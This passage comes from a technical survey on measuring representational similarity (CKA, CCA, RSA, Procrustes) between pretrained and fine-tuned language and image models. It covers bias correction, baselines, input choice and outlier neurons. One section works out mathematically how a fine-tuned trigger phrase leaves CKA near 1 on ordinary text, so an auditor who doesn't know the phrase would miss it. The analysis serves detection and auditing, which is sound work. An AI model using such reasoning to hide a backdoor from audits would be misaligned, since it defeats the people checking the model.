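| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 40,960 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Even with ten times as many examples as neurons, unrelated layers score 0.09.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for layers of different widths, which reduces to this one when the widths are equal. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. By their formula, standard CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, although the matrices are unrelated.

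Real layers usually have a lower chance level than the table suggests, because their neurons don't vary independently. If the variances of the principal components are unequal, the same five steps give a chance level of about γ/(n + γ), where γ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many components account for the variance. A layer of 4,096 neurons with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of 0.05 on 1,000 examples. The participation ratio can differ between layers, so the chance level can vary with depth even though every layer of a transformer has the same width.

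Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different sizes within two families, always on 1,024 images. The score needed to exceed chance rose with the combined width of the two layers being compared, with a correlation of 0.88.

### Inflation between related layers

A fine-tuned layer is rarely unrelated to its pretrained version, but the bias affects related layers too. Gröger and colleagues prove this for random layers that share part of their signal. If the number of examples stays fixed and the layers get wider, CKA approaches 1 however little the layers share. Applying the five steps to their construction gives

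measured CKA ≈ c + (1 − c) × p/(n + p)

where c is the value that CKA would reach with unlimited examples. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 examples, a true value of 0.5 appears as 0.90. Fine-tuning can then produce a large change that looks like a small one.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the true CKA to 0.7 in two models, one with 768 neurons per layer and the other with 4,096. On 1,000 examples, the narrow model scores about 0.83 and the wide one about 0.94. A researcher might conclude that larger models change less when fine-tuned, although the two changed equally.

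### Removing the diagonal

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which records each example's similarity to itself and is not evidence that two layers agree. In a wide layer with p units, each diagonal entry is about p while the others are about √p in size, so with few examples the diagonal dominates both Gram matrices and makes them look alike.

The debiased estimator sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and replaces HSIC with

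HSIC₁ = [S − 2R/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

Here S is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. R is the sum, over all examples, of each example's row total in K times its row total in L. T is the grand total of K times the grand total of L. The terms with R and T handle the centering without bringing the diagonal back. For unrelated layers, the bracket averages zero. Debiased CKA uses HSIC₁ in both the numerator and the denominator, and it can be slightly negative.

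In the experiment with random matrices, debiased CKA stayed near zero at every width. Murphy and colleagues then compared two image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. Standard CKA rose from layer to layer of the classifiers, but it also rose when they shuffled the brain data so that recordings no longer matched images. For magnetoencephalography, the real and shuffled data had equal standard scores. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for real functional MRI data. A researcher with only the standard scores would have interpreted the rise as a finding about the classifiers. Kornblith and colleagues had already described debiased CKA in an update to their 2019 paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that the standard version kept appearing in publications.

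The debiased estimator corrects for a limited number of examples but not for a limited number of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the estimator can greatly underestimate similarity when a researcher records only some of a layer's neurons and the layer's activity varies in many more directions than the number recorded. This is a serious problem for brain recordings, but it arises in a fine-tuning study only if the researcher keeps a random subset of neurons to save storage.

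### Minibatch CKA

Nguyen and colleagues needed the debiased estimator because they computed CKA in batches of 256 examples. They average HSIC₁ over all batches, separately for X with Y, X with itself and Y with itself, and only then divide:

minibatch CKA = mean HSIC₁(K, L) / √(mean HSIC₁(K, K) × mean HSIC₁(L, L))

They made ten passes through the test set, sampling batches without replacement within each pass, and proved that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset. With the standard HSIC, averaging more batches would not lower the chance level, which would stay at 4,096/(256 + 4,096), or 0.94, for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

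*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) is a good example of checking for bias. It uses the debiased estimator on 25,000 examples and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, so examples far outnumber neurons. After shuffling the pairing of examples, it gets a score of at most 0.00054.

### How many examples are enough

Debiasing corrects the average score, but the score still varies with which examples are sampled. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) tested how many images CKA needs to give a stable score, using 64 image models and between 1 and 40 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Linear CKA and most RBF versions were stable at 10,000 images, but RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance needed 30,000 to become stable.

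The study then drew 500 random subsets for each pair among six of the models. Linear CKA barely varied across subsets of 10,000 images, while the narrow RBF version varied slightly more even with 30,000. This is expected, because only near neighbours affect the score at that bandwidth.

These numbers are a reasonable starting point for language models, but they come from separate images. If each token is a row, 10,000 rows may come from only 100 prompts. Tokens from the same prompt share a topic and context, so those rows carry less information than 10,000 unrelated examples would.

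### CCA-based indices on wide layers

The problem is worse for CCA, because all correlations equal 1 once neurons outnumber examples. With fewer neurons, the mean squared correlation between two unrelated layers is about k/(n − 1), where k is the number of directions in each layer and n is the number of examples. For 600 directions and 1,000 examples, this is 0.60.

Gröger and colleagues found that on unrelated random data, PWCCA approaches its maximum once the layer is about as wide as the number of examples, while SVCCA hardly responds to width. Wu and colleagues, however, dropped both indices from their analysis of brain responses to 1,000 images because the large number of measuring points had inflated the scores. The SVCCA results probably differ because Gröger and colleagues reduced every layer to a small, fixed number of components, whereas Wu and colleagues kept as many as it took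 to explain 99 percent of the variance.

Like CKA, Procrustes distance has a chance level that depends on layer width. RSA stayed near zero on unrelated data. The overlap between each example's k nearest neighbours in the two representations has a chance level of k/(n − 1) with n examples, whatever the width. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 examples, that is about 0.01.

### Permutation tests

To find out whether a score exceeds chance for the examples and layer at hand, a researcher can shuffle the rows of Y, so that each example in X is paired with a random example in Y, and compute the index again. Gröger and colleagues turn this into a correction that works for any index with a known maximum:

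1. Compute the score s on the correctly paired data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and recompute the score. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort the shuffled scores together with s, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

In the earlier example, a true CKA of 0.5 appeared as 0.90 and unrelated layers scored 0.80. With τ at about 0.80, the corrected score is (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.5. In simulations, the corrected CKA closely matched the debiased one. Shuffling adds little computation for CKA, because the Gram matrices need computing only once. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

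The test assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If the rows are tokens, the shuffle should keep each prompt's tokens together.

If a study reports only the score for its most similar pair of layers, the correction for chance has to account for that selection, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data repeatedly, applying the same shuffle to every layer and recording the highest score each time. They then compare the reported maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

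A permutation test is of little use for determining whether fine-tuning changed a model, because a fine-tuned layer almost always resembles its pretrained version more than a shuffled copy does. The useful result is τ, which shows how much of the scale from 0 to 1 is available for measuring change.

### Untrained networks

Comparing the pretrained layer with the same layer of a randomly initialised network measures how much similarity arises without any learning. Two networks can agree partly because both received the same inputs. Shuffling destroys that agreement but an untrained network preserves it, so the untrained network will often give the higher baseline on structured inputs such as text. Gröger and colleagues ran a version of this control with random inputs and pairs of unrelated random networks. Standard CKA rose with width while the corrected score stayed at zero, so finite-sample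 bias explained all the measured similarity in that case.

### Repeated runs with different seeds

The most informative baseline for fine-tuning is a second run from the same pretrained weights with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order of the training data. Comparing the two runs shows how much of the measured change depends on the seed. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) uses SVCCA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance to compare fine-tuned models in this way.

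Suppose the pretrained layer has a CKA of 0.80 with each of two fine-tuned copies. If the copies have a CKA of 0.97 with each other, fine-tuning changed both in much the same way, and the change probably reflects the task. If their CKA with each other is also about 0.80, much of the change is specific to each run. Comparing each copy only with the pretrained model would not distinguish these cases.

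The similarity between networks trained from different seeds can also serve as a baseline. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) studied meta-learning, in which a network learns starting weights that it can adapt to a new task in a few training steps. The study measured the CCA similarity between two networks trained from different seeds before either had adapted, after one had, and after both had. The similarity hardly changed, which suggests that adaptation changed the representations little. The test can miss small changes, because separately trained networks already score well below 1.

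The usefulness of a seed baseline depends on the index. In the specificity test by Ding and colleagues, which PWCCA failed, layer 7 of one BERT model was closer under CKA to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Under Procrustes distance, the layers within a network had to be four or five apart for the same result. A change from fine-tuning has to be larger to stand out from seed variation under Procrustes distance than under CKA, and much larger under PWCCA.

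### Recalibrating claims that models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rose with model size. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with 204 pairings of a vision model and a language model. The layers had between 0.19 and 8 times as many neurons as examples. By the formula above, the chance level could be as low as 0.16 at the smallest ratio and as high as 0.89 at the largest.

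Researchers measured the correlation between language models' capability and their similarity to vision models, before and after a permutation correction for choosing the best pair of layers.

| Index | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (10 neighbours) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

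Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, while models' representations increasingly place the same inputs near each other. The trend doesn't disappear entirely, since a correlation of 0.45 remains for linear CKA. Debiased CKA still had a correlation of 0.65 before correction, probably because deeper models have more pairs of layers to choose from. Debiasing therefore doesn't make it safe to report only the best layer.

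The result concerns how similarity changes with capability, not whether models are similar. All 204 pairings scored above chance at the 5 percent level. Wu and Khosla point out that the result also doesn't show that models agree more about neighbours than about overall layout, and their own comparison of language models found the reverse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also describes the contrast between strong local agreement and weak global similarity as unexplained.

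### Fixed cut-offs

Some studies interpret scores using fixed thresholds. In *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) follow a convention for correlation coefficients, treating 0.8 to 1 as "fairly similar" and anything below 0.5 as dissimilar. They fine-tuned two 12-layer code models on five tasks and used RSA on 5,000 code snippets to compare each layer with its pretrained version. The bottom nine layers scored above 0.8 on every task, so they concluded that only the top layers change substantially.

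RSA has a chance level near zero, so a score of 0.8 is well above chance. Using 0.8 as a cutoff for similarity fails for standard CKA, because two unrelated layers can score that high. The cutoff can also miss large changes. If two fine-tuning runs with different seeds have a CKA of 0.99 with each other, a CKA of 0.85 with the pretrained model is a large change, even though it is above the cutoff.

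Shi and colleagues also tested their conclusion by freezing layers in a model trained to find code matching a written query. Training all the layers gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.720, where 1 means the right snippet always comes first. Freezing the bottom nine layers gave 0.718 and cut training time by 84 percent. Freezing ten gave 0.710, and freezing eleven gave 0.694. These results support freezing the lower layers, but performance declined gradually, with no sharp drop when they froze layers with similarity scores below 0.8.

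## How the choice of input data changes the result

Even with enough examples to rule out chance, the same two models can get very different scores on different inputs. Inputs that resemble each other tend to have similar activations in almost any network, so a similarity score partly measures the dataset. Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations much more on some inputs than on others, so the score depends on how many of the strongly affected inputs are in the dataset.

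### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Suppose a layer multiplies each input by a matrix W of random weights, with p columns and independent entries of mean 0 and variance σ². The inner product of the activations for two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢWWᵀxⱼᵀ. On average, WWᵀ equals pσ² times the identity matrix, so this inner product is on average pσ² times the inner product of the inputs. In a wide enough layer, the actual value is close to this average, and the layer's Gram matrix is roughly a constant times the Gram matrix of the inputs. The same is true of a second layer with different random weights, so CKA between the two layers is close to 1, although neither has learned anything. Real layers also apply a nonlinear function, which distorts the input similarities a little more at each layer, so the effect is strongest near the input.

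Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, tested CKA on ResNet-18, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They damaged two copies by adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight, and fine-tuned another copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On the first-layer activations for 20 CIFAR-10 images, CKA was higher between the two damaged networks (0.99) than between the pretrained network and its fine-tuned copy (0.95).

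### Regressing out the input similarities

Cui and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain:

1. Compute K₀, the Gram matrix of the raw inputs (here, the pixels).
2. For each network, find the multiple of K₀ that best fits the layer's Gram matrix K. This multiple is α = Σ(K₀ × K) / Σ(K₀ × K₀), where both sums run over all matching entries.
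3. Subtract it, which leaves K − αK₀.
4. A true Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but the remainder may have some. Set these to zero and rescale the rest.
5. Compute CKA between the two corrected matrices.

With this correction, the pretrained and fine-tuned pair scored higher (0.72) than the damaged networks (0.43), as expected. The same method works for RSA, using squared distances instead of inner products and skipping step 4.

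Suppose K₀ accounts for 90 percent of the sum of squared entries in each of two Gram matrices, and the remaining 10 percent is unrelated between them. CKA is then 0.9. Step 3 removes K₀, which leaves the matrices with nothing in common, so the score would be 0. Step 4 removes negative eigenvalues, which raises the score somewhat because two matrices without negative eigenvalues can't have a negative overlap. This may be one reason the damaged networks still scored 0.43. The small sample may also have contributed, since Cui and colleagues used the standard formula on only 20 images.

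The correction can also hide a change. Suppose fine-tuning made the layer stop reflecting the input similarities but left the other 10 percent of its Gram matrix as it was. Ordinary CKA with the pretrained layer would fall to 0.32, while corrected CKA would be 1, because step 3 removes the part that changed. If two layers both preserve the layout of the pixels, a researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning disturbed the layer has reason to count that similarity, but one who wants to know whether the two models learned the same things doesn't, so reporting both scores covers both questions.

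### Deep layers and text

The correction assumes that input similarities affect the Gram matrix linearly and additively, and that the remainder is independent of them. Cui and colleagues tested the first assumption on a pretrained ResNet-18 by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarities to the regression. The extra terms hardly improved the fit, although they helped slightly in deep layers.

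In a larger experiment, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet classifier with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how often the similarity was significantly higher than between randomised networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified none of the 50 pairs against networks randomised with noise, and 28 percent against networks with shuffled weights. Corrected CKA identified all of them in both cases, but at most 4 percent from the fifth block on. They suggest that the deep layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also tried subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the pixels'. This helped CKA only marginally, and it discards whatever the earlier layers had in common.

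For text, step 1 is already difficult because token IDs are arbitrary labels, whereas images have a natural similarity in their pixels. Researchers could compare token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token, but these come from pretraining and fine-tuning may change them. The corrected score then depends on which input similarities the researcher chose.

Even so, the correction made a large difference in Cui and colleagues' test on text. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, separately in English, Spanish, Polish and Russian. They expected a language less like English to change the model more, and measured each language's likeness to English by how often a trained classifier failed to tell the two apart. The rank correlation between this measure and the similarity of the pretrained and fine-tuned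 models was −0.36 for CKA and 0.92 for corrected CKA. In a parallel test on four styles of image, the correction raised it only from 0.80 to 0.90. Four languages is a small sample, and the expectation could be wrong, since a model that learned the task badly might also change little, and the Russian model performed worst. In another of their tests, which checked whether similarity predicts how accurately networks classify corrupted images, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

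Some of the agreement that text produces has little to do with meaning. Wu and Khosla ran their 16 language models on lists of invented words, which have no meaning or grammar, and found an average RSA of 0.31. The average was about 0.48 on ordinary sentences with one word replaced by an invented one.

Two models that rely on different features can also look alike on a particular test set. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that this can happen when features occur together in the test data but the models use them to different extents. For example, if every negative review in a test set is long and every positive one is short, a model that separates reviews by sentiment and one that separates them by length would arrange the examples in much the same way. Adding short negative reviews and long positive ones would reveal the difference.

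### Text from the fine-tuning task and text from elsewhere

Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuned BERT models differed much more from pretrained BERT on text from the task each was fine-tuned on than on Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. The task text came from examples held out of fine-tuning, either MNLI sentence pairs or SQuAD questions and passages.

Two checks make the result more convincing. The scores hardly changed when Merchant and colleagues used the training examples instead, so memorisation doesn't explain the gap. The task inputs, unlike the Wikipedia sentences, join two pieces of text, but the pattern was similar when the researchers used only the first piece. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the gap either.

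More recent language models can also change more on inputs from the domain they were further trained on, but not all do. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained several models after pretraining on about 27 billion more tokens, which included mathematics, code and science. They compared three 8-billion-parameter models before and after this stage, using 200 inputs each from Wikipedia, general web text and a set of school maths problems. In Granite 3.3, CKA at the last layer was about 0.89 on Wikipedia and on web text but 0.63 on the maths problems. In Nemotron-H, CKA on maths fell to 0.41 at layer 48, and at the last layer it was 0.75 on maths and 0.93 on Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 was an exception, since its lowest CKA was 0.71 on web text and 0.78 on maths. Runwal and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data may explain why the models differ, but they had no access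 to that data.

### A rare trigger or a narrow domain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to behave differently whenever a rare trigger phrase appears. Assume that fine-tuning leaves the activations unchanged on inputs without the trigger, and replaces them on inputs with the trigger by unrelated activations that have the same mean and covariance. Let f be the share of test examples that contain the trigger.

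1. On the other examples, Y equals X, so the covariance between X and Y is (1 − f) times the covariance of X.
2. The covariance of Y is the same as that of X.
3. In the formula CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖), the numerator is therefore (1 − f)² times the denominator, and with enough examples

CKA = (1 − f)²

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's activations only on sentences that contain a trigger phrase. On text without the trigger, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models is exactly 1, whatever the fine-tuned model does when the phrase appears. CKA is 0.998 if one test sentence in 1,000 contains the trigger, 0.81 if one in ten does, and 0 if they all do. These values are for new activations of ordinary size. If the trigger pushes activations far from the others, a handful of examples can dominate the score.

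Mixing domains can hide a change even when many test inputs are affected. Suppose half the inputs are maths problems and half are prose, and that one direction separates the two groups with a variance of 100. Within each group, the activations also vary along a hundred other directions with a variance of 1 each. Fine-tuning on maths now replaces everything within the maths group but leaves the two groups where they were. On maths alone, CKA is 0, and on prose alone it is 1. On the mixture,

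CKA = (100² + 100 × 0.5²) / (100² + 100) ≈ 0.99

When the inputs mix maths and prose, the direction that separates the two dominates the similarity score. Fine-tuning didn't change that direction, so the score can hide changes within each domain. Scoring each domain separately avoids this problem, because centering within a domain removes the difference between the two domains' means.

### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

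*One Model to Translate Them All?* shows how much a score can depend on which part of the text the activations come from. It fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, one for each direction of translation between English and each of four Indian languages. It then averaged each layer's activations separately over the tokens of the source sentence and those of its translation. The table gives linear CKA at layer 36, the last layer. Its last two columns average the comparisons with the three copies fine-tuned on the other languages in the same direction.

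| Fine-tuned to translate | Pretrained model, source | Pretrained model, translation | Other copies, source | Other copies, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| English to Telugu | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Hindi to English | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Telugu to English | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

In both translation directions, the copies agree closely on English, the language they have in common, and much less on the other language. The result also depends on the layer. Two layers before the last, the English-to-Hindi copy was more similar to the pretrained model on the translation (0.94) than on the source (0.72), whereas in the last layer it was more similar on the source. Averaging over layers 28 to 36 hides nearly all of these differences. For the models that translate out of English, the average similarity between copies was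 0.83 on source tokens and 0.80 on translation tokens.

The choice of tokens mattered in practice because the goal was to merge the copies by combining their weights. Translation quality was measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. For translation into English, the best merged model averaged 22.1, compared with 32.6 for the separate models. For translation out of English, the averages were 3.6 and 18.2. CKA on the translation tokens fits this result, while CKA on the source tokens suggests the opposite. Restoring the language-specific upper layers improved the merged models' translations, which is further evidence that the mismatch there mattered.

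Many studies run the models only on prompts, which can leave out the text where fine-tuning has the most effect. After the extra training stage, Runwal and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. CKA between the models before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer on Wikipedia text, web text and maths questions. Yet the share of correct answers on a set of harder maths problems rose from 43 to 65 percent in Llama 3.1 and from 62 to 83 percent in Nemotron-H. Runwal and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the geometry of the representations. However, they did not measure CKA on the models' own solutions, which typically ran to more than a thousand tokens, so the representations may have changed while the models were working through a problem.

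Generated tokens are harder to compare because the two models usually write different answers, so token 50 of one answer has no counterpart in the other and the rows of X and Y no longer match. The usual solution is to run both models on one fixed answer. If the pretrained model wrote it, the text may not include the situations in which the fine-tuned model behaves differently. If the fine-tuned model wrote it, the pretrained model has to process text that it would rarely produce. A human-written reference, as in the translation study, favours neither model but may be unlike what either would write. Computing the score on answers from each model would show how much it depends on this choice.

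### One token or an average

Using the last token instead of an average over all tokens can change the score as much as changing the text. Suppose each token's activation is the sum of two parts with equal variance, spread over the same directions. One part is shared by all tokens in a prompt and might represent the topic, while the other is specific to each token. If fine-tuning replaces the token-specific part everywhere, half of each token's variance is new, and CKA on individual tokens is 0.5², or 0.25. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the variance of the token-specific part to a hundredth, so CKA on the averages is (1/1.01)², or about 0.98.

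If fine-tuning replaced only the activations at the last token of each prompt, CKA would be 0 on the last token and above 0.99 on activations averaged over all tokens. This could easily happen in a model trained to choose its first word differently, because the model predicts that word from the last token. In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is often the same marker, so its activations differ between prompts only because of the text before it. Last-token activations are therefore good for detecting changes in how the model will respond, but poor for detecting changes in how it represents individual words.

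Li and colleagues use one row for every token, which keeps token-specific changes visible but gives a 500-token prompt ten times the influence of a 50-token one. Randomly sampling the same number of tokens from each prompt would correct this. The translation study averages the source and the translation separately, which distinguishes reading from writing but still hides changes to individual tokens.

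### Sentences that share a property

Random sentences differ mostly in topic, so a similarity score computed on them mostly measures how similarly two models represent topics. Wu and Khosla tested this by holding one property fixed at a time. For each of five properties, they used a language model to generate 150 varied sentences, called anchors, and 50 more sentences for each anchor that matched it on that property. They computed RSA between pairs of their 16 models within each group of 50 and averaged the results.

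| Sentences compared | Mean RSA |
|---|---|
| The 150 varied anchors | 0.48 |
| Same underlying task, different wording | 0.52 |
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.50 |
| Same surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| Same relation, different people or things | 0.44 |
| Same grammatical form, different content | 0.33 |

Agreement between the models was lowest on sentences that shared a grammatical form but differed in topic. This held at every depth and also under Procrustes and a regression-based measure. One possible explanation is that part of the models' agreement on varied sentences comes from grammatical form, which no longer contributes when every sentence has the same form. These comparisons are between different pretrained models, so a model and its fine-tuned copy would probably score higher throughout. Even so, the same set of models can score 0.33 or 0.52 depending on the sentences.

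In a second experiment, Wu and Khosla gave one model altered versions of the sentences that the other model read. Adding or removing a negation, as in "nobody is riding" and "a person is riding", reduced RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "the president advised the doctor" and "the doctor advised the president", hardly changed it. If fine-tuning altered how a model represents these roles, RSA on ordinary sentences might therefore barely change. A researcher studying these roles would do better to build a test set from such swapped pairs, which differ mainly in who did what to whom.

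### How far a score carries over to other inputs

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes a toy model that can be used to calculate how much the similarity score between the same two representations can vary. Four neurons respond to the direction of a stimulus, each most strongly to one direction, and these four directions are 90 degrees apart. A neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between its own direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. If all four neurons' directions are rotated by 45 degrees, a linear readout can still recover the stimulus exactly, so the layer holds the same information as before.

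Linear CKA between the original and turned versions depends on the test stimuli. It is 0.82 on four stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, but exactly 1 if all four are shifted by 22.5 degrees, because the two Gram matrices are then identical. On many stimuli spread evenly around the circle, it is 0.94. So a small test set can exaggerate a difference or hide it completely.

For large trained models, the order of the scores carries over to new data better than the scores themselves. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computed CKA between all pairs of 64 image models on each of 23 datasets. The scores varied across datasets, most of all for pairs of intermediate similarity, but if one pair of models was more alike than another on one dataset, it usually was on other datasets too. The correlation between scores on two datasets averaged 0.76 over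 all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Consistency was much lower for aircraft photographs and medical images. *Wild Comparisons*, by Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, tested inputs from a shifted distribution and also found that rankings between models held up better than the values.

A finding that one fine-tuning method changes a model more than another is more likely to hold on new inputs than a specific CKA value such as 0.9. But the evidence for this comes mostly from general-purpose models trained on broad data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that training on less varied data affected how consistent similarities were across datasets, and a model fine-tuned on a narrow domain is closer to that case.

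Inputs seem to matter less when comparing layers within a single model. Liu and colleagues found largely the same change points in Llama 2 7B Chat on several test sets. This is useful for choosing layers before fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that a comparison before and after fine-tuning would be equally stable.

### Which inputs to report

For most fine-tuning studies, a reasonable minimum is two separate scores per layer, one on unseen text from the fine-tuning task and one on general text that resembles the pretraining data. If both scores are high, the change is small on both kinds of input or lies in directions the index gives little weight. If only the task-text score is low, the change is probably specific to the task. A low score on general text suggests that fine-tuning has altered the model more widely than intended, which is worth checking by testing the model on unrelated tasks.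 The baseline from a second fine-tuning run has to use the same inputs as the main comparison, because two runs may produce similar representations on general text but different ones on task text.

If the aim is to relate similarity to performance, the inputs should come from the task. In the study of 64 image models, CKA closely tracked differences in accuracy on datasets that covered a single kind of object. It tracked them only weakly on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had low CKA.

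The most informative test set for a suspected trigger phrase is the same sentences with and without it. If CKA between the pretrained and fine-tuned models is 0.99 on the plain sentences and 0.6 on those with the phrase, the phrase must have caused the difference, since nothing else in the sentences has changed. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase can't build this test set, and by the formula above, adding more general text won't help if the phrase never appears in it.

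## Outlier dimensions and outlier examples

An outlier dimension is a neuron, or column of the representation matrix, whose activations are far larger or more variable than those of other neurons. An outlier example is an input, or row of the matrix, whose activations lie far from those of all other inputs. Either can largely determine a CKA score, because CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which the examples vary most. The two often occur together in recent language models, where a few neurons have extremely large activations on a few tokens.

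### Neurons that dominate similarity

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each of the 768 neurons in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet contributes to the cosine similarity between tokens. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per neuron, so they averaged each neuron's term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single neuron contributed at least 99 percent of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one neuron had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

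Centering removes a constant activation, however large, so a neuron can dominate CKA only if its activation also varies a lot between examples. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant neuron and recomputed all the similarities. The new similarities explained only 5 percent of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 of BERT, and only 3 percent in the last layer of XLNet. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 23 percent after three neurons were removed. Euclidean distance gave similar results, so RSA based on it has the same weakness. Merchant and colleagues used uncentered cosine similarity on BERT, so their RSA scores for the upper layers may largely reflect a few neurons.

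Timkey and van Schijndel then set one neuron at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The neurons that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. Their activations correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation.

### Outlier dimensions after fine-tuning

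Outlier neurons can nevertheless carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small language models on five binary classification tasks and counted a neuron as an outlier if its variance was at least five times the average. Outliers in the pretrained models generally remained outliers after fine-tuning, and the top three in GPT-2 stayed the same. The pattern was weaker in the smallest Pythia models, where no neuron was an outlier in more than 70 percent of the runs. GPT-2 had by far the largest outlier, with a variance of 3,512, compared with 4.9 for the largest in BERT. Fine-tuning raised the variance of GPT-2's outliers further.

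Rudman and colleagues then tried to do each task with only the highest-variance neuron, answering "yes" or "no" depending on whether its activation was above a threshold. Average accuracy was 79.7 percent in GPT-2, compared with 81.9 percent for the whole fine-tuned model, and 69.4 percent in BERT, compared with 83.6 percent. So in some models, the neuron that dominates a similarity score can do the task almost as well as the whole model.

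This is consistent with the earlier result because the two studies tested different things. Timkey and van Schijndel switched neurons off in pretrained models, which tests whether the model uses them to predict words. Rudman and colleagues fitted a threshold to a neuron's value after fine-tuning, which, like a probe, shows only that the answer can be read from that neuron. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models generally do serve to predict frequent words, and that most of them aren't outliers in earlier layers. Deleting outlier neurons before computing a similarity score can therefore discard a real effect of fine-tuning.

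### Massive activations in recent models

Many newer language models have far larger outliers, known as massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports a definition that requires a model's largest activation to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of 13,248 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 30,848 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

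An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced these activations through Llama 2 7B in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*. They arise in the second layer, in a few fixed neurons such as 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They persist through the middle layers until values of opposite sign gradually cancel them near the output. An and colleagues found such outliers in both pretrained and fine-tuned models. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the activations of the affected neurons also stay in almost fixed ratios to one another across prompts.

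A few very large activations can dominate a layer's variance. Suppose each prompt has 100 tokens, each token is one row of the activation matrix, and one neuron has an activation of 1,000 on the first token and about 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. If the other 4,095 neurons each have a variance of 1, this neuron holds 71 percent of the total. Variance can be this concentrated in real models too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Models without such large activations needed hundreds of components.

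### Opposite errors from one neuron

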